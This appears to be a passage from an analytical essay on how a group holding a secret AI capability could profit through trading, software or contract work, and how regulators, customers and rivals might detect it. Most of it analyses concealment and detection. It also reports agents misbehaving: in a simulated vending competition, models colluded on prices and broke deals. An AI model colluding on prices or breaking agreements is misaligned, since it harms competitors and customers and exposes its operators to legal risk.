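Polymarket records bets on a public blockchain, so anyone can watch them, but the accounts don't carry their owners' names. In October 2024 four accounts began betting millions of dollars that Donald Trump would win the presidential election. Online gamblers quickly spotted them and spent the month trying to find out who was behind them. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Polymarket Betting Spike Is Finally Explained*, they chatted with the man who ran the accounts, but could only guess from his sentence structure that he spoke French.

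Polymarket had more success. By 23 October, about three weeks after the large bets started, it had found that one French national owned all four accounts (Fortune, 2024). Bloomberg's *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024) reported that he had spent more than $45 million and had a background in financial services. According to Swissinfo, Polymarket found no sign of manipulation and attributed the bets to his "personal views of the election".

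Outsiders could estimate the French trader's profit before he had made it. Three days before the election, *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) relayed a report that he could win $80 million. After the vote, Bloomberg first estimated his profit at $48 million, while the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put it at $78.7 million, as The Block reported. Chainalysis then linked as many as eleven accounts to him and raised its figure to more than $85 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Analysis Boosts Trump Whale’s Polymarket Haul to $85 Million* (2024). The bets were all on public record, but the estimates nearly doubled within days of the election because they depended on knowing which accounts were his.

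His method became known only because he described it. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had paid for private polls asking people whom their neighbours would vote for, on the theory that some Trump supporters would not admit their support. Nobody could have learned this from the record of his bets, which would have looked the same if he had been using an AI forecaster or had simply been a rich man with a strong opinion.

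### Why warnings about Madoff failed

The financier Bernard Madoff reported steady gains of roughly 10 percent a year for decades, supposedly from trading options and shares in large American companies. He made no such trades for his clients and paid withdrawals with other clients' money. When he confessed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, of which they had put in less than $20 billion.

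The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff from 1992 onward. The best came from Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's returns. Markopolos found that Madoff's strategy could not produce them, partly because there were not enough options in the market for a fund of that size. He first wrote to the SEC in 2000. The SEC examined Madoff more than once, but its staff never checked with an independent party whether he had traded. They spent much of their effort looking for front-running, in which a broker profits by trading ahead of its customers' orders.

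Madoff's case is the reverse of trading with a secret AI, because his returns were false and his real method was simple, but it gives some idea of how people respond to returns they can't explain. Investors took Madoff's returns as proof of skill, while a rival and some journalists were suspicious. The regulator looked for a kind of offence it already knew and missed the actual fraud. A group with genuine but unexplained profits would probably also be suspected of fraud or insider trading long before anyone thought of a new AI system. It could answer suspicions of fraud more easily than Madoff could, since its broker could confirm that the trades were real.

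### From unusual profits to an unknown AI

An observer first has to rule out luck, which is very hard to do from returns alone over a short lead. Suppose 10,000 traders have no edge. By the earlier rule for the error in a Sharpe ratio, about 400 of them would still show a ratio of at least 3 after four months. About 13 would after a year, and probably none after two years. An observer who picked out the best performers after four months would find hundreds of lucky traders for every one with a secret system.

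Profits that last long enough to rule out luck still have many possible explanations. The trader could have better data, faster computers, inside information, or a strategy with a hidden risk of a large loss. Learning that the trader uses AI would not show that the AI is unusual, because hedge funds commonly use it. An observer would have to show that the trader's AI is far more capable than any commercially available AI, and trading profits are poor evidence of that. DeepMind apparently made no money from trading despite its strong AI team, and the Medallion fund was earning exceptional returns long before modern AI existed.

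Medallion is also the best evidence that a method can stay private after its profits are widely known. Its success made it famous among investors and gave competitors a strong reason to copy it. In 2014 a US Senate investigation into its taxes published details of its bank loans and the scale of its trading. In 2021 its current and former owners agreed to pay back taxes and penalties that press reports put at up to $7 billion. Neither the investigation nor the settlement disclosed the forecasts behind its trades. Zuckerman's 2019 book described the people and the general approach but, as far as is known, not in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the fund. Medallion kept its method secret for more than thirty years, which is far longer than any plausible lead in AI would last.

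The comparison with Renaissance has limits. Renaissance employs hundreds of people who are well paid to stay, and outsiders don't need to know what they do as long as they pay their taxes and obey trading rules. An AI group would be hiding something that other laboratories were trying to build, so a much smaller leak could expose it. An employee who left for another laboratory might reveal that the system exists, which could matter more than the details of how it trades.

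Stronger evidence would probably come from outside the market. Steady profits in unrelated markets would be harder to explain if the handful of people earning them also had a computing bill far larger than ordinary trading requires. The broker normally sees only the profits, however, and the cloud provider sees only the bill. A regulator with the power to request both sets of records could connect them, but it would first need a reason to ask, and SEBI's order suggests that high profits would not be enough.

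## Selling software

Unlike a trader, who needs only a broker, a software company has to persuade many people to pay it, and some of them will want to know who they are paying. But it can use that revenue to grow without loans or collateral.

Access to the system is probably the most valuable thing a group could sell, because customers would find uses the group would never think of, but selling it would end the secret. The group could instead sell ordinary programs the system has written, such as an accounting package. A buyer would get only what the program does. A product that passes customers' requests to the system, such as a legal assistant far better than its rivals, is closer to selling access, because customers can test the system by using the product.

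### From a finished program to money in the bank

A group can't spend the revenue from a program until it has found customers and they have paid. The table roughly outlines the steps and how much a better AI would help with each.

| Step | Selling to consumers | Selling to companies | What a better AI shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Weeks or months | Months or years | Most of it |
| Distribution | App stores, advertising, word of mouth | Sales staff, trials, references | Marketing and support work, but not earning trust |
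| Security review | App store check, usually days | Questionnaires and audits, often months | Paperwork |
| Contract | Standard terms, one click | Lawyers on both sides | Drafting |
| Payment | Days by card, a month or more through an app store | Often 30 to 90 days after the invoice | Almost nothing |

Some of these delays don't depend on the seller's ability. Large customers often ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an outside auditor checks that the seller followed its own security rules over a period that is commonly three to twelve months. Suppose a company needs six months to build a product, two to find its first large customer, two for the security review, one for the contract and two to get paid. It receives its first money after thirteen months. If an AI system builds the product in two weeks, the total falls to seven and a half months, still nearly twice as long as a four-month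 lead.

Selling to consumers, as Tegmark's fictional media company did with its 49-cent episodes, avoids most of this. A company can also sell to individuals first and to their employers later. Lovable, a Swedish firm whose product builds apps from plain-language descriptions, has grown partly this way. Its chief executive, Anton Osika, told Fortune (2025) that about half its customers had company accounts, mostly because one person had started using Lovable and brought it to work. He said some of these accounts had become multimillion-dollar contracts. Silicon Canals reports that Lovable still had to add features company buyers expect, including single sign-on, private projects and a data opt-out.

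### The fastest growth on record

Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, grew from $1 million to $1 billion of annualized revenue in two years, doubling about every ten weeks. Walker (2025), in *Cursor Achieved 1M to 1B in Revenue in Just Two Years*, found no precedent for this in the history of software. Annualized revenue had passed $500 million by June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Anysphere, Now Valued at $9.9 Billion, Breaks AI Revenue Records*, 2025), and in November Cursor announced that it had passed $1 billion with a staff of over 300. It was $2 billion in February 2026 and $3 billion at the end of April, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, which also reports that more than 3,000 customers each pay at least $100,000 a year. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock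 Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026).

Lovable launched in November 2024 and claimed a $100 million run rate eight months later, according to Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025). It claimed $400 million with 146 employees by February 2026, and more than $500 million by June. The Next Web notes that Lovable's figures are self-reported and unaudited. Cursor's run rates also come from the company or the press rather than published accounts.

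Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is probably the best precedent for a private group because it took no outside investment. Its founder said in August 2022, weeks after the generator opened to the public, that the company was already profitable. The press reported 2023 revenue of about $200 million and a staff of around 40.

| Company | Revenue | Staff | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
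| Cursor | Run rate above $1 billion, November 2025 | Over 300 | About $3.3 million |
| Lovable | Run rate of $400 million, February 2026 | 146 | About $2.7 million |
| Midjourney | About $200 million in 2023, as reported | About 40 | About $5 million |

Revenue per employee makes Cursor and Lovable look leaner than they are. Both built their products mainly on other companies' models, so the thousands of people who develop those models don't appear in their headcounts. Both also had a lot of outside capital. Cursor raised $900 million in June 2025 and another $2.3 billion that November, and Lovable raised $200 million in July 2025.

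Anthropic has grown even more. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, but it required some of the largest computing contracts in the world.

These companies are the winners among many thousands of startups, so their growth is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They also all sell AI, their own or someone else's, to customers who came for the AI. A group hiding its capability would have to compete as an ordinary software company, and according to Walker, no such company has ever grown this fast.

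A better model can also take customers from an established product quickly. Anthropic supplied models to Cursor and then launched a competing product, Claude Code, in February 2025. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates that Claude Code's run rate passed Cursor's late that year and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. Insiders at an AI company could hope for something similar, because the company already has approved contracts, a way to take payment and customers who trust its name. A private group has none of these, and a thousand times more money would not get it through a customer's security review much faster.

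### Run rates and money received

Lovable's run rate, as Osika explained to Fortune, is the previous month's revenue times twelve, which for a fast-growing company is far above anything it has received. Suppose a new company sells $1 million of software in its first month, then $2 million, $4 million and $8 million. After four months it can announce a run rate of $96 million, but it has collected $15 million at most. If its customers pay 60 days after the invoice, it has collected only the $3 million from the first two months. (Customers who pay for a year in advance have the opposite effect, and some software companies offer discounts to get them to do so.)

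The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of Lovable's total revenue on its way to a $100 million run rate, which means sales of $8.3 million in the latest month. Over the eight months, Lovable would have taken in about $17 million if sales had doubled every month, or about $38 million if they had risen by the same amount each month. A group on the same path whose lead ended after four months would have taken in between $1 million and $10 million. For Anthropic, steady percentage growth in run rate from $1 billion to $65 billion over nineteen months implies total revenue of about $27 billion.

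The new company would have to pay its costs out of this $15 million. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, but leaked accounts summarised by Fortune (2026) show revenue of $13.07 billion for the year. The direct cost of providing the service was $7.5 billion, or 57 percent of revenue, and after research, marketing and administration OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If direct costs took the same share of the new company's money, it would have $6.4 million left before paying wages.

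A group that sold finished programs would have lower running costs than one that sold access, which would have to pay for computing every time a customer sent a request. A program that runs on the customer's own machine costs the seller almost nothing to run, so the group would pay for most of its computing once, while building the program.

### Writing code and shipping products

AI coding tools have increased programming activity much more than software releases, which suggests that programming speed is not the main constraint on software companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Together, the tools, including agents that work unattended, raised the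 number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users install) by 30 percent.

They explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. With their best estimates of the model's two parameters, a stage's output is

(0.75 × a⁻³ + 0.25 × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

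where a is the output of the previous stage and h is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. Doubling a raises the stage's output by 43 percent. Even an unlimited a raises it by only 59 percent, because people can check and combine only so much code. Five such stages lie between writing lines of code and releasing a product, and each one absorbs part of the gain. Carrying the formula through all five shows that infinitely fast code writing would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people still did everything else. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, but it fits the early autocomplete tools well, which raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent.

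The limit applies only while people do the later stages. Agents that also test and combine code increased releases more than autocomplete did. A secret system that could do every stage itself would face no such limit until its products reached the market.

The evidence from the iPhone app market is more discouraging. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people don't have the attention for more of them. A better AI would help a great deal if the problem is quality, but not much if it is attention. The data also leave out software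 that companies buy or build for their own use, where the largest contracts are.

AI may not explain all of the increase in releases across the industry. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports that software packages first published after ChatGPT's launch had about 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But packages from 2019, well before modern AI coding tools, already had 10.

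The most impressive case on the other side is the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the work took 11 days, with about 64 agents running at once at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed.

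Sumner works for Anthropic and has an interest in the result, but anyone can inspect Bun's code. The project is an example of insiders building software with a model that the public couldn't use. A private group with $10,000 could not have afforded it at those prices, though a group that owned its system would pay only for the computing.

Translating an existing program is easier to automate than inventing one that people want, because the old version defines what the new one should do, whereas no test exists for whether customers will like a new product. Bun's test suite already had over a million checks that did not depend on the programming language, so the agents could tell at once whether they had broken anything.

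Writing code also took up less than half of the 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the agents finished the first translation in about two days, but none of it ran. They spent another 12 hours fixing compiler errors and much of the remaining time getting the tests to pass. After Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, Anthropic took about five weeks to ship it inside Claude Code. On 19 July, 66 days after the merge, Willison (2026) found that Bun's latest official release was still the old version, though users could install a preview of the new one. For this widely used program, checking and releasing the code took at least six times as long as producing it, even though the company had a strong incentive to show off its model.

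### How far AI agents can run the business

A small group would also want agents to handle pricing, purchasing and customers. In June 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs reported on Project Vend, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the model had instructions to make a profit and could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. The shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

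Newer models with better tools, including customer-tracking software, did much better. Anthropic says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, when the project expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that manipulation by customers and legal mistakes remained serious problems. In a similar trial at a newspaper's offices, according to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

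Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated version, also run by Andon Labs, in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers who may try to cheat it. In a recent competitive test, three models ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sales from a single vending machine are limited, so the simulation measures how reliably a model runs a business over a long period, not the most it could earn.

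The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Real companies that agree on prices with competitors break the law in most countries, so a group that left its agents unsupervised might be investigated for price-fixing even if nobody suspected its AI capability.

Agents can already close simple deals. Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell goods for its employees, who did not approve the individual deals. But a company that spends $100,000 a year on software wants a person to sign the contract and somebody to sue if the product fails. A better AI could probably do most of the work at a business like Lovable, which would then need far fewer than 146 people. It would still need some staff, though, and each of them might wonder how such a small firm produced so much.

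### What customers and rivals can learn

AI developers sometimes test new models under false names, which gives some evidence of how long a model stays anonymous. On 3 April 2025 OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, offered a free model called Quasar Alpha. In *"Stealth" model* (2025), OpenRouter said only that Quasar Alpha came from one of the model laboratories, and warned that it would log everything users typed.

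Users connected Quasar Alpha to OpenAI within days. Kilo's *Quasar Alpha* points out that the codes the model attached to its requests for outside tools had the same format as OpenAI's, and that it accepted an optional "name" field that only OpenAI and xAI supported. 16x Prompt reports that Quasar Alpha and other OpenAI models mishandled a Chinese phrase that OpenAI's software treats as a single token, the unit in which language models read text. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, and DewflowAI's *Mystery Solved* reports that Quasar Alpha had been an early version of it.

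Such guesses sometimes rest on weaker evidence. When a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in March 2026, some of the evidence linking it to the Chinese developer DeepSeek was thin. Reuters found that it gave the same training data cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot, but two developers could easily have the same cutoff. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter had identified the model's maker.

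The technical clues to Quasar Alpha's origin came from comparing it with OpenAI's existing models and software. Such clues would identify insiders who reused their employer's software, but not a private group that had never released anything. DewflowAI also lists hints that needed no comparison, including the model's replies that it was ChatGPT and a post by Altman that mentioned quasars. Users would notice the capability whether insiders or a private group sold it. Quasar Alpha became the most used model on OpenRouter for programming within days of its launch, and rivals can try such a model as easily as anyone else. They can also train their own models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, copies some of the model's skill without revealing how it works, and so shortens the seller's lead.

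Demand for a good anonymous model can be very large when it is free. Users ran 15.5 trillion tokens in 30 days through Ox Alpha, another free model of undisclosed origin, according to a third-party copy of OpenRouter's figures on Hugging Face. At $2 per million tokens, that usage would have brought in $31 million, but many of those users would presumably have gone elsewhere rather than pay.

Finished programs reveal much less, but searching one can show which components it contains. After Sumner wrote that recent versions of Claude Code used the new Bun, Willison searched the program on his own computer for a version number and found one that Bun had not yet officially released. His search could not have shown that an AI had translated the code in 11 days. That became known because Bun develops its software in public and Sumner described the work. So many programmers now use AI that obviously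 machine-written code would seem less odd than a small firm releasing large, well-tested products every week. Competitors in the same market would be the first to notice such a firm.

Companies that buy software learn more about it than consumers do because they send sellers security questionnaires. These commonly cover who can see the customer's data, which outside suppliers process it and, increasingly, which AI models the product uses. A group selling a program that runs entirely on the customer's machine could answer honestly without mentioning how it wrote the code. If the product sent customers' data to the secret system, the group would have to disclose that system, lose the sale or lie in a document that the customer could later use in court.

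## Contract work and consulting

Contract clients describe what they want and pay for the finished work, so a group with a secret AI capability wouldn't have to guess what people will buy, as it would with software, and could start with very little money. The client gets a floor plan, a translation or a repaired database, and may not know or care that an AI produced it. But each job needs a client who trusts the group, and the group has to keep finding new clients.

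### How much clients spend

Tegmark's fictional Omegas began with small tasks on Mechanical Turk and stopped at $1 million a day to avoid attention. The real site was too small to pay them that much. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis estimated in 2018 that it had more than 100,000 workers, of whom a little over 2,000 were active at any given time. Hara and colleagues, using records of 3.8 million tasks, found that same year that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. These figures suggest that the site paid workers a total of roughly $100,000 a day. Hara and colleagues also found that the average customer paid more than $11 an hour, although low payers posted most of the work. If all the work had paid $11 an hour, the total would still have been only about $530,000 a day.

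Since Prometheus could do only half of the task categories, a more realistic limit is around $50,000 a day, or $18 million a year, which is still a lot for a group starting with $10,000. However, the estimate is eight years old, and both customers and workers can now use public models for transcription and image labeling. In a small 2023 experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise medical abstracts.

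Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work done online, is much larger. Clients spent $914 million there in the third quarter of 2026, according to Upwork (2026), or about $10 million a day. A year earlier, Upwork (2025) reported 794,000 active clients, who had spent an average of $5,036 each, or about $4.0 billion in all. The company's own estimate of the yearly earnings of the whole freelance economy is $1.5 trillion (Upwork, 2025), but this presumably includes a lot of work that people have to do in person.

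The largest contracts are in outsourced IT services and management consulting. Accenture, which sells both, reported revenue of $69.7 billion for the year to August 2025, about seventeen times what clients spent on Upwork. Accenture employed about 779,000 people, so its revenue per employee was roughly $89,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about a million management analysts, its term for consultants, with median pay of about $101,000 in 2024. Their wages alone come to around $100 billion a year.

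| Market | Spending per day |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, estimated from 2018 figures | About $0.1 million |
| Upwork, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 million |
| Accenture, year to August 2025 | $191 million |

### What AI agents can finish

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, was an early attempt to measure AI work in dollars. It tested models on more than 1,400 software jobs, worth $1 million in total, that one company had posted on Upwork. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000, mostly by choosing between other people's proposals rather than by writing code.

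GDPval, which OpenAI released that September, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the models' answers with human ones without knowing which was which. At launch, the judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2.

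On the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of whole freelance projects, the same model scored 2.5 percent. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe hiring 358 freelancers through Upwork, buying samples of their past work and cutting 550 projects down to 240. Each project has the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. The work includes 3D models, architectural drawings, animation, audio editing and data analysis.

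An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. Three human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agree 94.4 percent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. They were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about $290 each, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheap work. The agents' failures were often crude. Evaluators found 35.7 percent of the deliverables incomplete and 17.6 percent corrupted or in an unusable format. Failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing, collecting data from websites, and charts that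 need only code.

Agents have improved quickly since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder had reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, but it was based on only 218 projects because the American government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. In July 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had no score higher than Fable 5's. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

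Part of the increase comes from a better setup. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs on a full desktop computer and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. This suggests that even a group without a secret capability could get more out of a model than a casual user does.

The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes agents look more employable than they are. It also leaves out back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily check it in a web browser. Agents would probably do better at that than at architecture. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both the index and GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean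 that an AI could do a whole job.

### Why good task results can still lead to failed contracts

GPT-5.2's scores of 70.9 and 2.5 percent differ partly because the two tests cover different work. GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models, and the Remote Labor Index has more design and video. But a contract also has many parts, and a client can reject the whole delivery because of one bad part. If a project has ten parts and an agent does each acceptably 71 percent of the time, all ten will be acceptable only about 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per part, the agent finishes 90 percent of such projects. (The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they come together, more projects succeed.)

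A contractor also has to know when the work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and tuned it so that its overall pass rate on older models matched the human pass rate. The judge then passed 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3 percent. Even if the judge approved every project that people passed, clients would have rejected more than half of the projects it approved.

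The Center's explanation is that checking a deliverable takes the same computer skills as making it. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. An AI judge that didn't open the model could miss this, but the builder would find out. A group could hire people to check its agents' work, but it would have to pay them and let them see the work. Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises an Upwork study which found that agents did considerably better when people gave them feedback, though Upwork has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

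A group that knew its system's strengths could instead bid only on suitable work and get an acceptance rate well above 15.8 percent. In the Remote Labor Index, an agent's success rate does not fall as the work gets longer. Agents can do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. But anyone with a public model can choose the same jobs, so prices for those jobs are under the most pressure.

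### One team of agents on a freelance marketplace

Suppose a private group sets up an agency on a marketplace like Upwork, run by AI agents much more reliable than Fable 5. The agency wins five jobs a week at $600 each, close to the average in the Remote Labor Index. Clients accept 80 percent of the work and pay nothing for the rest. The marketplace takes 15 percent of what they pay. Computing costs $50 a job, whether or not the client accepts the work. Payment arrives two weeks after delivery.

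Four accepted jobs bring in $2,400 a week. After $360 in fees and $250 for computing, the group keeps $1,790 a week, or about $93,000 a year. Over a four-month (seventeen-week) lead, it is paid for fifteen weeks of work but pays for computing in all seventeen, which leaves about $26,000. A good freelancer could earn as much. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Weekly profit |
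|---|---|
| None | $1,790 |
| Computing is free | $2,040 |
| Clients accept every job | $2,300 |
| The team wins twice as many jobs | $3,580 |
| Each job pays $6,000 and needs ten times the computing | $17,900 |

Better or cheaper AI labour would add much less to the team's income than more clients or larger jobs. Anthropic's rewrite of Bun used about 64 agents at once. If the team ran that many and each took a full day per job, it could finish 448 jobs a week, about ninety times as many as it wins. The insiders' $10 million would hardly help either, because the team already has far more computing power than its work requires.

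A group could run more teams, but to make $1 million a day it would need about 3,900 of them. Together they would take in more than 13 percent of everything clients spend on Upwork. Most marketplaces allow a person only one account, so the group would have to recruit thousands of people or make up fake identities.

With Fable 5's acceptance rate of 15.8 percent, the original team would make about $150 a week, and five out of six clients would be unhappy. It would not stay in business long, because ratings affect who gets hired. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, education, job history, ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8 percent less predictive of who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed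 to language models. The freelancer's posted hourly rate became more predictive. A newcomer with low prices has slightly better chances than before, but reputation still matters a lot.

The small jobs newcomers would start with are also becoming scarcer. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's management told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Clients who once paid for a poster or a short translation now make their own. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for all projects. Postings for writing fell by 32 percent in 2025.

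The same article reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the first quarter, while the average income per contract fell by 13 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours than others. Both can be true because well-paid work can become cheaper as more people learn to do it. Public AI lowers the price of whatever it does well. Someone with a secret capability can charge more than that price only for work that public models still get wrong, and clients have more reason to ask for a track record on such work.

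Marketplaces are starting to let software find and manage work, which may make it easier to run such a team. In August 2026 Upwork launched a service that lets freelancers send proposals, messages and finished work from inside an AI tool, and lets agents post jobs and look for people. Another new service connects an agent with a freelancer who is online and ready to start. A group could use it to hire people to check its agents' work. But if everyone can send proposals automatically, clients will get more of them and will probably give each one less weight.

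### Larger contracts

One $600,000 contract brings in as much as a thousand $600 jobs, and the group has to persuade only one client. Clients do buy work on this scale from freelancers. Upwork reports that contracts of $100,000 or more rose by 7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although its total revenue fell by about 8 percent.

Clients take much more care over these contracts. A large company often invites several bids and asks for references from similar projects, a few years of accounts and proof of professional liability insurance, which covers losses from bad advice or faulty work. The firm may also have to pass the security review that software sellers face. If choosing a supplier takes four months, the first stage of the work takes one, and the client pays 60 days after the invoice, the first payment arrives after seven months. A faster AI would shorten only the month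 of work.

The client may also want to know who will do the work, and the contract may name them. Suppose a group has ten members, and each $600,000 contract lasts six months and names two people full time. The group can honestly take on five contracts at once, which bring in $6 million a year. If each contract needs only one day a week from each named person, for meetings and decisions, the group can take on 25 at once and bring in $30 million a year. That would be $3 million per person, over thirty times Accenture's figure and about the same as Cursor's. The group would still need to find 25 clients willing to trust a firm of ten people.

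How much a group earns also depends on how clients pay. Under a fixed-price contract, a group that finishes a month of work in a day still gets the full fee. Under an hourly contract, it would earn very little unless it billed for hours nobody had worked, which is fraud. Clients pay for people's time under many consulting and IT contracts.

A small group could work as a subcontractor for a consultancy that already has the clients and insurance, or buy a services firm to get its customers. The consultancy would keep part of the fee, and its staff would see how quickly the work came back. Insiders at an AI company could get contracts more easily, because large companies already want to hire their employer.

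### The AI laboratories' consulting firms

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic set up firms that send engineers to work inside client companies and build AI systems for them. Unlike a company keeping its capability secret, these firms openly use AI to attract clients, but they still give some idea of what even a leading laboratory needs to sell services at scale.

OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, on 11 May, with the Spanish bank BBVA as one of the founding partners. Relaying a Wall Street Journal report, 赵 writes in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* that BBVA had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer showed the bank a different way to build it, in which some agents check the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent. Such engagements last from months to years and usually involve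 one to five engineers.

Investors paid most of the start-up costs. DeployCo raised more than $4 billion in a deal led by the private equity firm TPG, and Verdict's *OpenAI launches DeployCo for enterprise AI deployment* reports that $500 million came from the investment firm Brookfield. ServerNews' *Новое бизнес-подразделение OpenAI поможет клиентам во внедрении ИИ* puts the valuation at $14 billion and says that OpenAI promised outside investors a minimum return of 17.5 percent. That is an expensive promise for a consulting business, and it suggests that OpenAI badly wanted the investors' money, their customers or both.

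The customers may matter more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* reports OpenAI's claim that its partners' portfolios include more than 2,000 companies that could become clients. A private equity firm can press the managers of companies it owns to use a particular supplier. Even so, DeployCo was still choosing its first clients after it agreed to buy a second consulting business, Northslope. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, dates that purchase to July. Its first such purchase, Tomoro, had brought in about 150 engineers and specialists.

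Anthropic's venture, Ode, follows the same plan. It is a $1.5 billion firm that opened in July, according to Dina's *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that it has about 160 engineers and that Anthropic and the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each committed around $300 million. In August, Ode bought a consultancy, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*. Anthropic has also invested in a separate European firm, which Hg's *New AI transformation company raises funding to advance AI adoption in Europe* (2026) announced in November.

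By mid-November the two laboratories had about 800 of these engineers, most of them hired within the past year, according to a Barron's count in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. With one to five engineers per client, they could serve 160 to 800 clients at a time. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the ventures were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough people. Two companies with some of the best AI systems in the world still needed more human engineers to sell services, and spent heavily to get them.

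The Decoder also reports that DeployCo's engineers are meant to get early access to OpenAI's new models. A firm like this could in principle use an unreleased system to do better work for its clients and charge them for the results. This is the closest existing arrangement to insiders making money from a secret capability through contracts. But DeployCo's engineers work in the client's offices and connect the models to the client's data, so the client would see much of what the system could do.

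### The North Korean precedent

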